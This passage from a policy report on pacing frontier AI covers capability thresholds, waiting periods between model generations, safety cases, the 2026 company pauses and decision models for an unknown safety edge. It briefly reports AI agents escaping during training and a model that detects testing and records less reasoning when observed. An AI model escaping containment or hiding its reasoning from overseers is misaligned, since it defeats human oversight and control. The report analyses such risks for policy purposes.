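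In *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, Parekh (2026) explains that the thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capability. Risk assessments would start when a developer begins to train a frontier model or use it internally. This improves on rules that apply only at release, because most of the trouble in the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

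However, thresholds depend on tests, and the results can be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its own. A law would have to say what happens when a result is unclear, and that choice probably matters more than the exact wording of any threshold. If developers must stop until they have shown that a model is below the threshold, less informative tests lead to a larger margin. If the agency may act only once it has shown that a model is above the threshold, poor tests favour the developer.

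The US government already reviews some models before release, under an executive order of June 2026 that allows up to thirty days of access. In the first eight weeks after the order, officials also used export controls to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) objects that the government has published no criteria for its reviews. She points out that export rules for encryption have long included a published threshold in bits, while the government's methods of assessment stay classified. Publishing the criteria matters for safety as well as fairness, because developers can't keep a margin below a limit they don't know.

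Others doubt that Amodei's rules would bind anyone. Mowshowitz doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game, and he says that the labs have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, agrees with much of the essay but objects to Anthropic's conduct. The only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted would have let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent, which would leave no margin.

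### A waiting period between generations

Amodei's speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Parekh's post illustrates the idea with a picture of Amodei lowering control rods into a loop of AI building AI.

In reactor terms, though, the wait is more like delayed neutrons than a control rod. A control rod can end the reaction because it lowers k, whereas a wait only makes each generation take longer. If AI research is a runaway process, a wait will slow it but not stop it. Slowing it can still help a great deal, as it did in Fermi's pile.

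The effect depends on how fast the loop is already running. The table shows how many generations of models fit into a year, for two invented building times, if nobody can start on the next model until the wait is over:

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 days | 18 | 11 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

The best argument for Amodei's proposal is that the wait limits the number of generations a year, however fast the AI works. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six, and a 90-day wait about four. The wait makes a modest difference at first, but a large one once building the next model takes less time than the wait.

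The waiting rule has an equivalent of prompt criticality, though. While a new model waits, people and older models that have completed their own wait continue doing AI research. If the older models can sustain the acceleration by themselves, the wait hardly slows it. A developer could also avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. The rule also doesn't limit how large a single jump in capability can be.

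Critics mostly object that the waits are too short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that Amodei's policies would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without people. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations lead to a model that Anthropic can't stop. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that model by 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

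Whether the wait is long enough depends on what people have to find out. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity to declaring that it had. The laboratory trial of novices in biology took eight weeks, not counting preparation and analysis. A wait of 60 to 90 days therefore seems long enough for cybersecurity and barely long enough for biology, while 14 days is too short for either. None of these periods would have been long enough to discover what post-training could eventually do with a model like GPT-4.

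### Bans that consent can lift

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Simplicio, in the story of the bricks, would stop only if scientists agreed that adding more was dangerous. The statement reverses this, so disagreement among scientists would keep the ban in place.

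The statement also requires public consent, which no measurement could supply. People might accept or refuse a small risk of catastrophe in exchange for a large benefit, and engineers have no special authority to decide that for them. As a safety limit, the statement is weak because it applies only to superintelligence, and an AI could become catastrophic well before it outperforms people at nearly everything. Unless something else stops them earlier, developers could pass the edge of the safe band before they reach this limit.

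A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would fill part of that gap. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Only another law could lift the permanent ban.

The main proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What it limits | Value | Who sets it | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
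| Aguirre | computation | 10²⁷ operations to train, 10²⁰ a second to run | governments | an international agreement |
| MIRI's draft treaty | computation, and research on algorithms | 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ for post-training | member states | a decision by the members |
| Pachocki | log-perplexity and other measurements | not given | developers together | a milestone in monitoring |
| Altman and Brockman | capability relative to people | not given | not settled | proof of safeguards, greater human ability |
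| Amodei's thresholds | capability | not given | legislation and an agency | matching safety and security |
| Amodei's waiting period | use of a new model in AI research | 60 to 90 days | legislation and an agency | time |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | superintelligence | all of it | not stated | scientific consensus and public support |

Only the limits on computation and time are numerical, because people can count operations and days. The limits on capability relate more directly to the danger, but they aren't numerical because nobody yet knows at what test score a system stops being safe.

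Fist and colleagues take a different view of what should happen when a developer reaches a limit. If AI research became automated enough to pose severe risks, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that the benefits of slowing progress outweigh the harms. An agency could enforce this shift early more easily than a full stop, because it would cost companies less. But the shift is a weak response if the next model could cross the edge of the safe operating band.

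### What would justify raising a limit

The margin calculation suggests that evidence of more accurate measurement or faster response should count towards raising the limit, even though neither moves the edge. In the earlier example, the edge was at 100 hours, so a margin of 5 put the limit at 20 hours. If better tests cut the measurement error from a factor of 3.5 to 2, the limit could rise to 35 hours. If developers instead cut their response time from two months to two weeks, it could rise to 26.

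The limit could also rise because the edge of the safe band had moved, for instance because defenders had repaired the software that a model could attack, though such a gain may not last. A good rule would require strong evidence to raise the limit but let a single bad finding, such as a new way of eliciting abilities from old models, lower it.

A developer could present this evidence in a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies safety cases to training a new model. This matters because an agent can escape during training, as one of OpenAI's did in September.

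In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that making progress conditional on such arguments would fail. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A larger margin partly answers this objection. If the response took four months instead of two, the growth factor would be 2 instead of 1.4, and a developer that had planned for four months would still stop in time.

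His other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and they could officially approve a company that was proceeding dangerously. He also notes that thieves could steal a company's research advances even if it never deployed a dangerous model.

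He seems to be right about general claims that a very capable model is safe. Narrower claims are more promising, such as that a model with no internet access can't send anything out of a particular test environment. Engineers can test that claim by attacking the environment. A regulator could accept narrow cases and refuse general ones. In practice, developers could then raise limits on what a model may do inside a sealed system long before they could raise limits on its use elsewhere.

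### The stops of 2026

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Altman and Brockman said the company's second pause, after the September escape, put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

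Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, says no incident prompted the delay. The company has used the time to improve alignment, protect its model weights from theft, and find and fix more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving over a hundred more. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Smaller internal research and development projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

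If capability doubles every four months, a six-week delay is equivalent to a factor of about 1.3 in capability, and Anthropic's 14-day wait to a factor of about 1.08. The six-week factor is slightly smaller than the growth part of the margin in the first example, and the 14-day factor is much smaller. Both factors overstate the effect of the delays, because research continued in the meantime.

These stops show that a leading company can halt work worth a great deal of money, before an accident as well as after one. But the companies chose when to stop and for how long, and outsiders had no published figure to check those decisions against. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January, but it hasn't said what result would satisfy it.

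## Deciding whether to scale while the edge is unknown

Developers who pause have to decide when to start again, currently without knowing where the upper edge of the band is. In the story of the bricks, Salviati thinks that being unable to calculate the edge is a reason to worry more. A small model helps show when he is right.

### How uncertainty changes the risk of the next step

Suppose that capability stands at 100 on some scale and each new generation of models adds 10. If developers know that the edge is at 150, they can take four steps without any risk and stop at 140. If all they know is that the edge is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, the next step has a 10 percent chance of crossing it. If they survive that step, the edge must lie between 110 and 200, so the step after it carries a risk of 10/90, or 11 percent. In general,

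risk of the next step = size of the step / (highest possible edge − present capability)

The edge is at 150 on average in both cases, but uncertainty removes all four free steps. Salviati is right about that comparison.

More uncertainty doesn't always mean more risk. If the edge could be anywhere from 100 to 400, the risk of the next step is only 3.3 percent. This is partly because the wider range puts the average edge at 250, but a similar effect appears when the initial average is kept at 150. Suppose people once thought the edge could be anywhere from 0 to 300. AI has since reached 100 without a catastrophe, which rules out the lowest third of that range and leaves a 5 percent risk for the next step.

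| Original belief about the edge | What remains possible at 100 | Risk of the next step | Risk of the next four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| at 150 | 150 | 0% | 0% |
| 125 to 175 | 125 to 175 | 0% | 30% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 to 200 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 to 250 | 100 to 250 | 6.7% | 27% |
| 0 to 300 | 100 to 300 | 5% | 20% |

As the range widens, the risk rises and then falls. In *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, the economists Brozovic and Schlenker (2011) find a similar pattern for ecosystems that change abruptly at some unknown level of pollution. As uncertainty shrinks, the best amount of precaution can first increase and then decrease. They think this helps explain why regulators give conflicting advice. One side may refuse costly cuts in pollution until the uncertainty is smaller, while the other wants precaution because of the same uncertainty. They point out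 that the two sides can agree about their aims and about how the ecosystem works, and differ only in their initial beliefs about the uncertainty.

The low risks in the last rows depend on the assumption that the edge could be very high, and nobody has shown that AI would still be safe at three times its present capability. They also assume that the edge is equally likely to fall within any stretch of 10 points. If it is instead equally likely to fall within any doubling of capability, the risk of the next step in the range from 100 to 400 is 6.9 percent, about twice as high. Developers have no measurement for choosing between these two assumptions.

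An uncertain edge also makes the best estimate of its position less important. The environmental economist David Pannell gives an example in his blog post *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (Pannell Discussions, 2012). If a manager knows that a threshold is at 0.5, preventing a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 removes all the risk. When the threshold is uncertain, the same action in his example lowers the probability of a bad outcome by only 4 percentage points. He concludes that people shouldn't manage such a system as if there were a cliff at the best estimate. Similarly, if the edge for an AI system is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, stopping just short of the best estimate of 150 provides no special protection, because the edge is as likely to lie between 130 and 140 as between 150 and 160.

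### When a step is worth taking

Let B be the benefit of a step, p the risk that it causes a catastrophe, and L the loss in that case. The step is worth taking, on average, if

(1 − p) × B > p × L

which is the same as B > L × p / (1 − p). With a risk of 10 percent, the benefit has to exceed a ninth of the loss. With a risk of 3.3 percent, it has to exceed 1/29 of it. If a catastrophe would destroy everything people value, the next generation of models would therefore have to be worth more than 3 percent of all that, even in the widest range considered here. A step worth 1 percent would justify a risk of at most about 1 percent.

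The loss includes the benefits of the AI that people already have. Rodriguez (2026), on the podcast of the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, stresses that a halt to more powerful models would leave today's in use, and says that people are nowhere near making the most of them. If so, the usefulness of current models is a reason to take fewer risks with new ones, since B includes only what the next model would add.

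Taking smaller steps doesn't reduce the risk in this model. Ten steps of one point carry the same total risk as a single step from 100 to 110, because the risk depends only on how far developers go. Smaller steps would help only if developers got some warning before they crossed the edge, but in this model they learn only that they haven't crossed it yet.

A developer who learns only that scaling has been safe so far also has no reason to go further than originally planned. Suppose the developer judges that 110 is worth the risk but 120 is not. Reaching 110 safely doesn't change that judgement, because the developer already took into account what they would know at that point. To justify going further, the developer needs something new, such as a better test or a larger benefit than expected.

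*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) puts this kind of learning into a numerical model of the climate and the economy. The policymaker in the model doesn't know how much warming would cause an abrupt and irreversible change, and learns about the threshold by observing how the climate responds in each period. The possibility of such a change raises the optimal carbon tax, by more as time passes, and lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. The policymaker therefore tightens the limit but doesn't stop all emissions at once. This gives some support for approaching an unknown edge gradually, but only where people survive crossing it, as the model assumes, and can respond afterwards. If nobody survives, the loss is far larger, which strengthens the case for stopping.

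### When the catastrophe comes late

In the model so far, a catastrophe strikes as soon as developers cross the edge. With AI, it might come years later. Thieves might steal an AI system's weights and use them later, or somebody might find a way to bring out a dangerous ability long after release.

Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study this case. They show how to calculate the chance that past steps have already set a catastrophe in motion, which they call the legacy of the past. For example, suppose a step had a 10 percent chance of crossing the edge, and that crossing it brings a 50 percent chance of disaster in each later year. After one year without disaster, the chance that the step crossed the edge is still 5.3 percent. It falls to 2.7 percent after two years and 1.4 percent after three. A developer who releases a new model every few months takes many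 more steps before learning much about whether the first one crossed the edge.

They conclude that it can be best to stop experimenting and resume later. The example suggests that this could make sense for AI, because each year without a disaster makes it more likely that past steps were safe. But the right response to a large legacy also depends on whether people can still undo the step. If they can, a real chance of having gone too far is a reason to go back. If people were sure that a disaster was coming whatever they did, they would have less to lose by going on.

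### What waiting can be worth

The alternatives to taking a step now include waiting as well as never taking it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that if an action is irreversible and people will learn more about it later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, now called option value. Acting today gives up that value, so it can be a mistake even if acting is better on average than never acting.

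Suppose that a step would bring a benefit of 2, with a 1 percent risk of losing 100. On average it gains 0.98. If developers wait a year, they lose some of the benefit, d, but research during that year may reveal that the step is dangerous. Let s be the chance that the research would find the danger if it exists. Waiting is better than going ahead if

p × s × L > (1 − p) × d

If the year's delay reduces the benefit by 0.2, or a tenth, waiting is better as long as s is above 20 percent. If the research would find nothing, waiting only loses that 0.2.

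The choice therefore depends on what people would do with the time. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. He thinks current models are very informative, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. On his account, s in the formula was once close to zero and has since risen.

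Developers may not keep learning more from each new model they study. According to Rodriguez, testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. If later models are harder still to study, developers would learn more from a pause now than from an equally long pause later. Carlsmith's case for pausing in the sweet spot rests on the same reasoning.

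The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply a related argument to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, society learns about the risks of a new technology while industries adopt it, and the best policy is to adopt it gradually, usually speeding up as people learn. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the damage can be greater and there is more to gain by learning about the risk first. Their model covers misuse of a technology after it is adopted, but a developer can cross the edge during training, before any industry has adopted the system.

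### What waiting costs

People who accept that the risk is real disagree perhaps most about how much would be lost by delaying. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a family in a taxi that reaches a bridge as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. No sensible person would agree. If each passenger has 40 years left to live, the expected loss is 210,000 minutes per person, about 40,000 times what the jump would save.

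In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will die of something unless medicine improves enormously. Suppose someone with 40 years left could expect 1,000 more if superintelligence goes well, and would die at once if it goes badly. On average, that person gains years of life by taking the risk now rather than never, as long as the chance of disaster is below 96 percent. Bostrom mainly considers the interests of people alive now. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly to the brink of superintelligence, then pause briefly before using it fully.

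Building superintelligence now looks more worth the risk when the alternative is never building it than when the alternative is building it later. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 percent of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would end all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean losing only about that share of the population. Counting only people now alive, and every life equally, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, people should wait about eight years. If the research removes only a fiftieth each year, they shouldn't wait at all. Anyone who also counts future generations should wait longer, since extinction would prevent all of those lives and a delay would prevent very few.

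The economist Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much risk higher incomes could justify. In one example, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year, with a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life at six times what a person consumes in a year. If people value each doubling of income equally, they should use AI for T years, where T maximises

e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

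The first factor is the chance of surviving, and the second is the value of life at the income reached by then. The best T is 40 years. By then incomes would be 55 times as high, but there would be a one in three chance that everyone had died. Under another standard assumption, that extra income loses its value faster as people get richer, the best T is only four or five years and the total risk is about 4 percent. Jones also finds that longer lives can justify much more risk than higher incomes can, because people are then weighing lives against lives.

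Changing one assumption about how much people value money thus cuts the recommended time to continue from 40 years to under five. Economics can't settle which assumption is right, and nobody has a good estimate of the yearly risk either. In these models, faster growth alone is a weak reason to accept a large risk, except for people whose desire for more money doesn't fade as they get richer. A strong case for speed depends on AI saving a great many lives that would be lost if it were delayed.

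In his September essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. This is a serious reason not to delay needlessly. But existing models and specialised ones such as AlphaFold can do some of this medical work, so not building a more capable general model would forgo only the cures that require one.

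### Whether to slow the car or stop it

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see. He says that Amodei's first essay proposed slowing to about 50 km/h, but that the driver needs to stop. After Amodei announced Anthropic's 14-day wait, Häggström decided that 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

If the car keeps heading for the canyon, slowing down only delays its arrival. But a lower speed helps a driver who can see far enough ahead to brake in time. With a one-second reaction time and firm braking, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 from 85 and 28 from 50. A driver who can see 40 metres ahead can therefore stop in time from 50 km/h, but not from 85 or 90. Häggström's fog is too thick for the driver to stop in time from any of these speeds.

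For AI, the distance a driver can see corresponds to how far in advance tests can warn of a danger, and the stopping distance corresponds to how much capability grows before developers respond. The fog argument is stronger for takeover than for misuse, because tests are less likely to warn of a model that hides its intentions.

Slowing down also helps if developers will get better at locating the edge over time. Amodei expects that they will, because he thinks they can use the time for alignment research. Someone who doubts that the research will succeed has little reason to prefer a slow approach to a fast one, except that it delays crossing the edge.

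The metaphor also depends on the canyon being near. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, took METR's November report on Anthropic to mean that recursive self-improvement was much closer than people had thought, and called for emergency brakes almost immediately. In the model above, evidence of this kind lowers the top of the range and so raises the risk of every remaining step. It is a stronger reason to stop than the fog, because the canyon could be hundreds of kilometres away even in fog.

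In his second essay, Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, so he rejects the comparison to a roll of dice with fixed odds. In this report's terms, developers can lower p. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that carelessness would make the risk much worse and that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems. But he objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for much stronger systems.

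Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But if the edge is unknown, the company may not see convincing evidence of this in time. A promise to stop until somebody has shown that the next step is safe would be safer, but at present it might mean stopping for a very long time.

### Whether safety work makes the fall worse

People who want to slow down usually want to spend the time on safety. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety work could make matters worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher before she falls. If she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

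Their argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a safety failure, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will certainly happen. The second is that the more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be. The third is that safety measures increase the power AI can be expected to have by then. The fourth is that people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. Together these imply that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

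Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and examine several possible solutions. An optimist could deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and devices and gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas doing damage takes no precision. AI could also help with safety, but even if its power to protect roughly matched its power to harm, a brief imbalance would be enough to cause a disaster, and a later disaster would be worse.

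Another reply is to limit the damage of a failure instead of preventing it. They welcome some such measures, such as handles on the rock face, which make a fall both less likely and less severe. But limiting damage can also change when failures happen. Suppose the possible damage doubles every year, so that a failure in year five does 32 units of damage. If the failure is instead equally likely to come in year two or year eight, the average year is still five, but the average damage is 130 units.

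The weakest part of the argument is that it compares only the first failures. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the problem themselves with a terrorist who is going to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, when somebody can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town is now hit first, but it is obviously right. They answer that disaster from AI isn't certain in the same way, and that a small early failure might make a later one less likely. The second point holds only if people stop or learn after the small failure. After the Hugging Face attack, which killed nobody, OpenAI strengthened its defences, and within two months another of its models had escaped. If developers keep scaling after every failure, withholding safety measures mostly adds more failures.

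The story of the climber also leaves out the option of persuading her to come down. If a fall is certain and gets worse with height, she should stop climbing whether or not she has chalk. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this, and mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

It still identifies a real danger in using safety work to justify further scaling. Suppose the edge is at 150 and developers have stopped at 120. Better safeguards then raise the edge to 170, and developers treat this as permission to go to 150. The distance to the edge has shrunk from 30 to 20, and crossing it at the higher level would probably do more damage. Safeguards widen the margin only if developers scale up by less than the safeguards raise the edge.

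### When rivals drive on

Unlike a driver who stops in fog, a developer who stops scaling doesn't keep people safe if another developer goes past the edge, because the harm would reach everyone. A second model shows how this risk affects the decision.

Two developers are at 100, and each can take the next step. If only one does, it gains 5 and the other loses 3 by falling behind. If both do, each gains 2. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 100. The edge is in the same place for both, so it is no riskier for both to step to the same level than for one to do so. The table shows the average result for the developer in the first column, using the risks from the ranges of 100 to 200 and 100 to 400.

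| Risk and choice | Rival stops | Rival takes the step |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, stop | 0 | −12.7 |
| 10%, take the step | −5.5 | −8.2 |
| 3.3%, stop | 0 | −6.2 |
| 3.3%, take the step | 1.5 | −1.4 |

At a risk of 10 percent, each developer wants to stop if the other does, so an agreement to stop would hold without enforcement. But each also wants to go ahead if the other does, so each has to trust the other to stop. At 3.3 percent, each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, and both end up with −1.4 when they could have had 0. The race is therefore harder to stop at the lower risk. This means that a wide range of uncertainty can give each developer a reason to take a step that leaves everyone worse off.

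Rodriguez describes the same problem in the industry. Every week that a company holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and best researchers, so no company wants to be the first to pause. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez expects the pressure to grow as AI takes over AI research. Today, a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do all the research, the same pause could leave the company several months behind, with the gap still growing.

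Suppose that once AI research is fully automated, the first developer to take the step gains 12 instead of 5. Even at a risk of 10 percent, it would gain 0.8 on average by going ahead while its rival stops, so the agreement would no longer hold without enforcement. It would therefore be easier to agree on a limit before full automation than afterwards.

The table also bears on whether one company should stop alone. Häggström thinks it should, because anyone on course to destroy the world ought to take any chance to delay or avoid that, without conditions. He supports SURA (Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness), a proposal that the blogger Scott Alexander opposes. Mowshowitz and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin have replied to Alexander. If a rival of equal ability will take the step anyway, the company loses 4.8 in this model by stopping alone, and the risk does not fall. Stopping helps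 if the company is ahead, because the rival then reaches the edge later, or if the example persuades others to stop. Most of the case for SURA therefore depends on raising awareness.

Companies do influence one another, and Amodei's "race to the top" strategy relies on this. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that staying in the lead, which gives Anthropic more influence, also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, which is not worth it if even the best safety practices are inadequate. If a company's example can spread good practices, it might also spread a pause, but nobody has tested this with a long pause.

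### Agreeing on a limit to avoid an unknown threshold

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how groups cope with an unknown threshold in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put people in groups of ten. Each player had ten chips worth €0.10 and ten worth €1, and could keep them or give them to the group. Each chip given paid every player €0.05. In the basic version, each player lost €15 if the group gave fewer than 150 chips. Before deciding, each player proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

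When the threshold is known, each player's fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If the others have given 135 chips in total, a player who gives the last 15 avoids a €15 loss, so it pays to keep the agreement. Most groups reached the threshold, and this changed little when the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and cooperation collapsed. Once a group has given 100 chips, each further chip lowers the risk of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the ordinary payment. The ten players together gain €2, which is more than the €1 an expensive chip costs. But the player who gives that chip gets back only €0.20, so each player does better by keeping their expensive chips.

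In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg published a second experiment with narrower ranges. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow enough but hardly ever when it was wider, with a sharp line between the two. The payoffs of the first experiment imply where such a line should be. If the range is W chips wide, a chip is worth 15/W + 0.05 euros to the player who gives it, which exceeds €1 only if W is below about 16. A range from 142 to 158 would be roughly at that limit.

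The exact width depends on the payoffs, and the players were students playing for a few euros, not AI companies. But the reason for the collapse applies to AI too. When everyone knows that going slightly over the limit will probably do no harm, each party is tempted to do it. Research that narrows the range could therefore improve the estimate and, past some point, make the agreement hold by itself. AI is a long way from that point, since testers often can't say precisely where a single model stands, let alone where the edge is.

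Governments could instead create a known threshold by attaching a penalty to the limit. At a risk of 3.3 percent, a developer gains 1.5 by breaking an agreement that its rival keeps. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty of a little over 3 is enough to deter it. If automated research raises the prize for going first to 12, the penalty has to be about 17. The penalty starts exactly at the limit, wherever the real edge is, so it can deter developers who disagree about the edge. But they must believe that somebody will inspect and punish, which is much harder to arrange between rival states than within one country.

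The economist Florian Diekert offers a more hopeful result for agreements without enforcement. He models rivals who share a resource that collapses if they use too much of it. The catastrophic threshold can help them coordinate. The more valuable the level of use they know to be safe, the less they experiment beyond it. For AI, this again suggests that rivals would find it easier to stop while they are still getting a lot out of existing models. However, Diekert's users share one resource, and none of them can gain a lasting lead by going first, as an AI developer might.

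Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it would join a pause only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. If the developers all believed that the next step carried a 10 percent risk and a prize of 5, such an agreement would be enough, provided each could check that the others were keeping to it. If they put the risk at 3.3 percent, each would still gain by breaking the agreement, so the pause would also need penalties.
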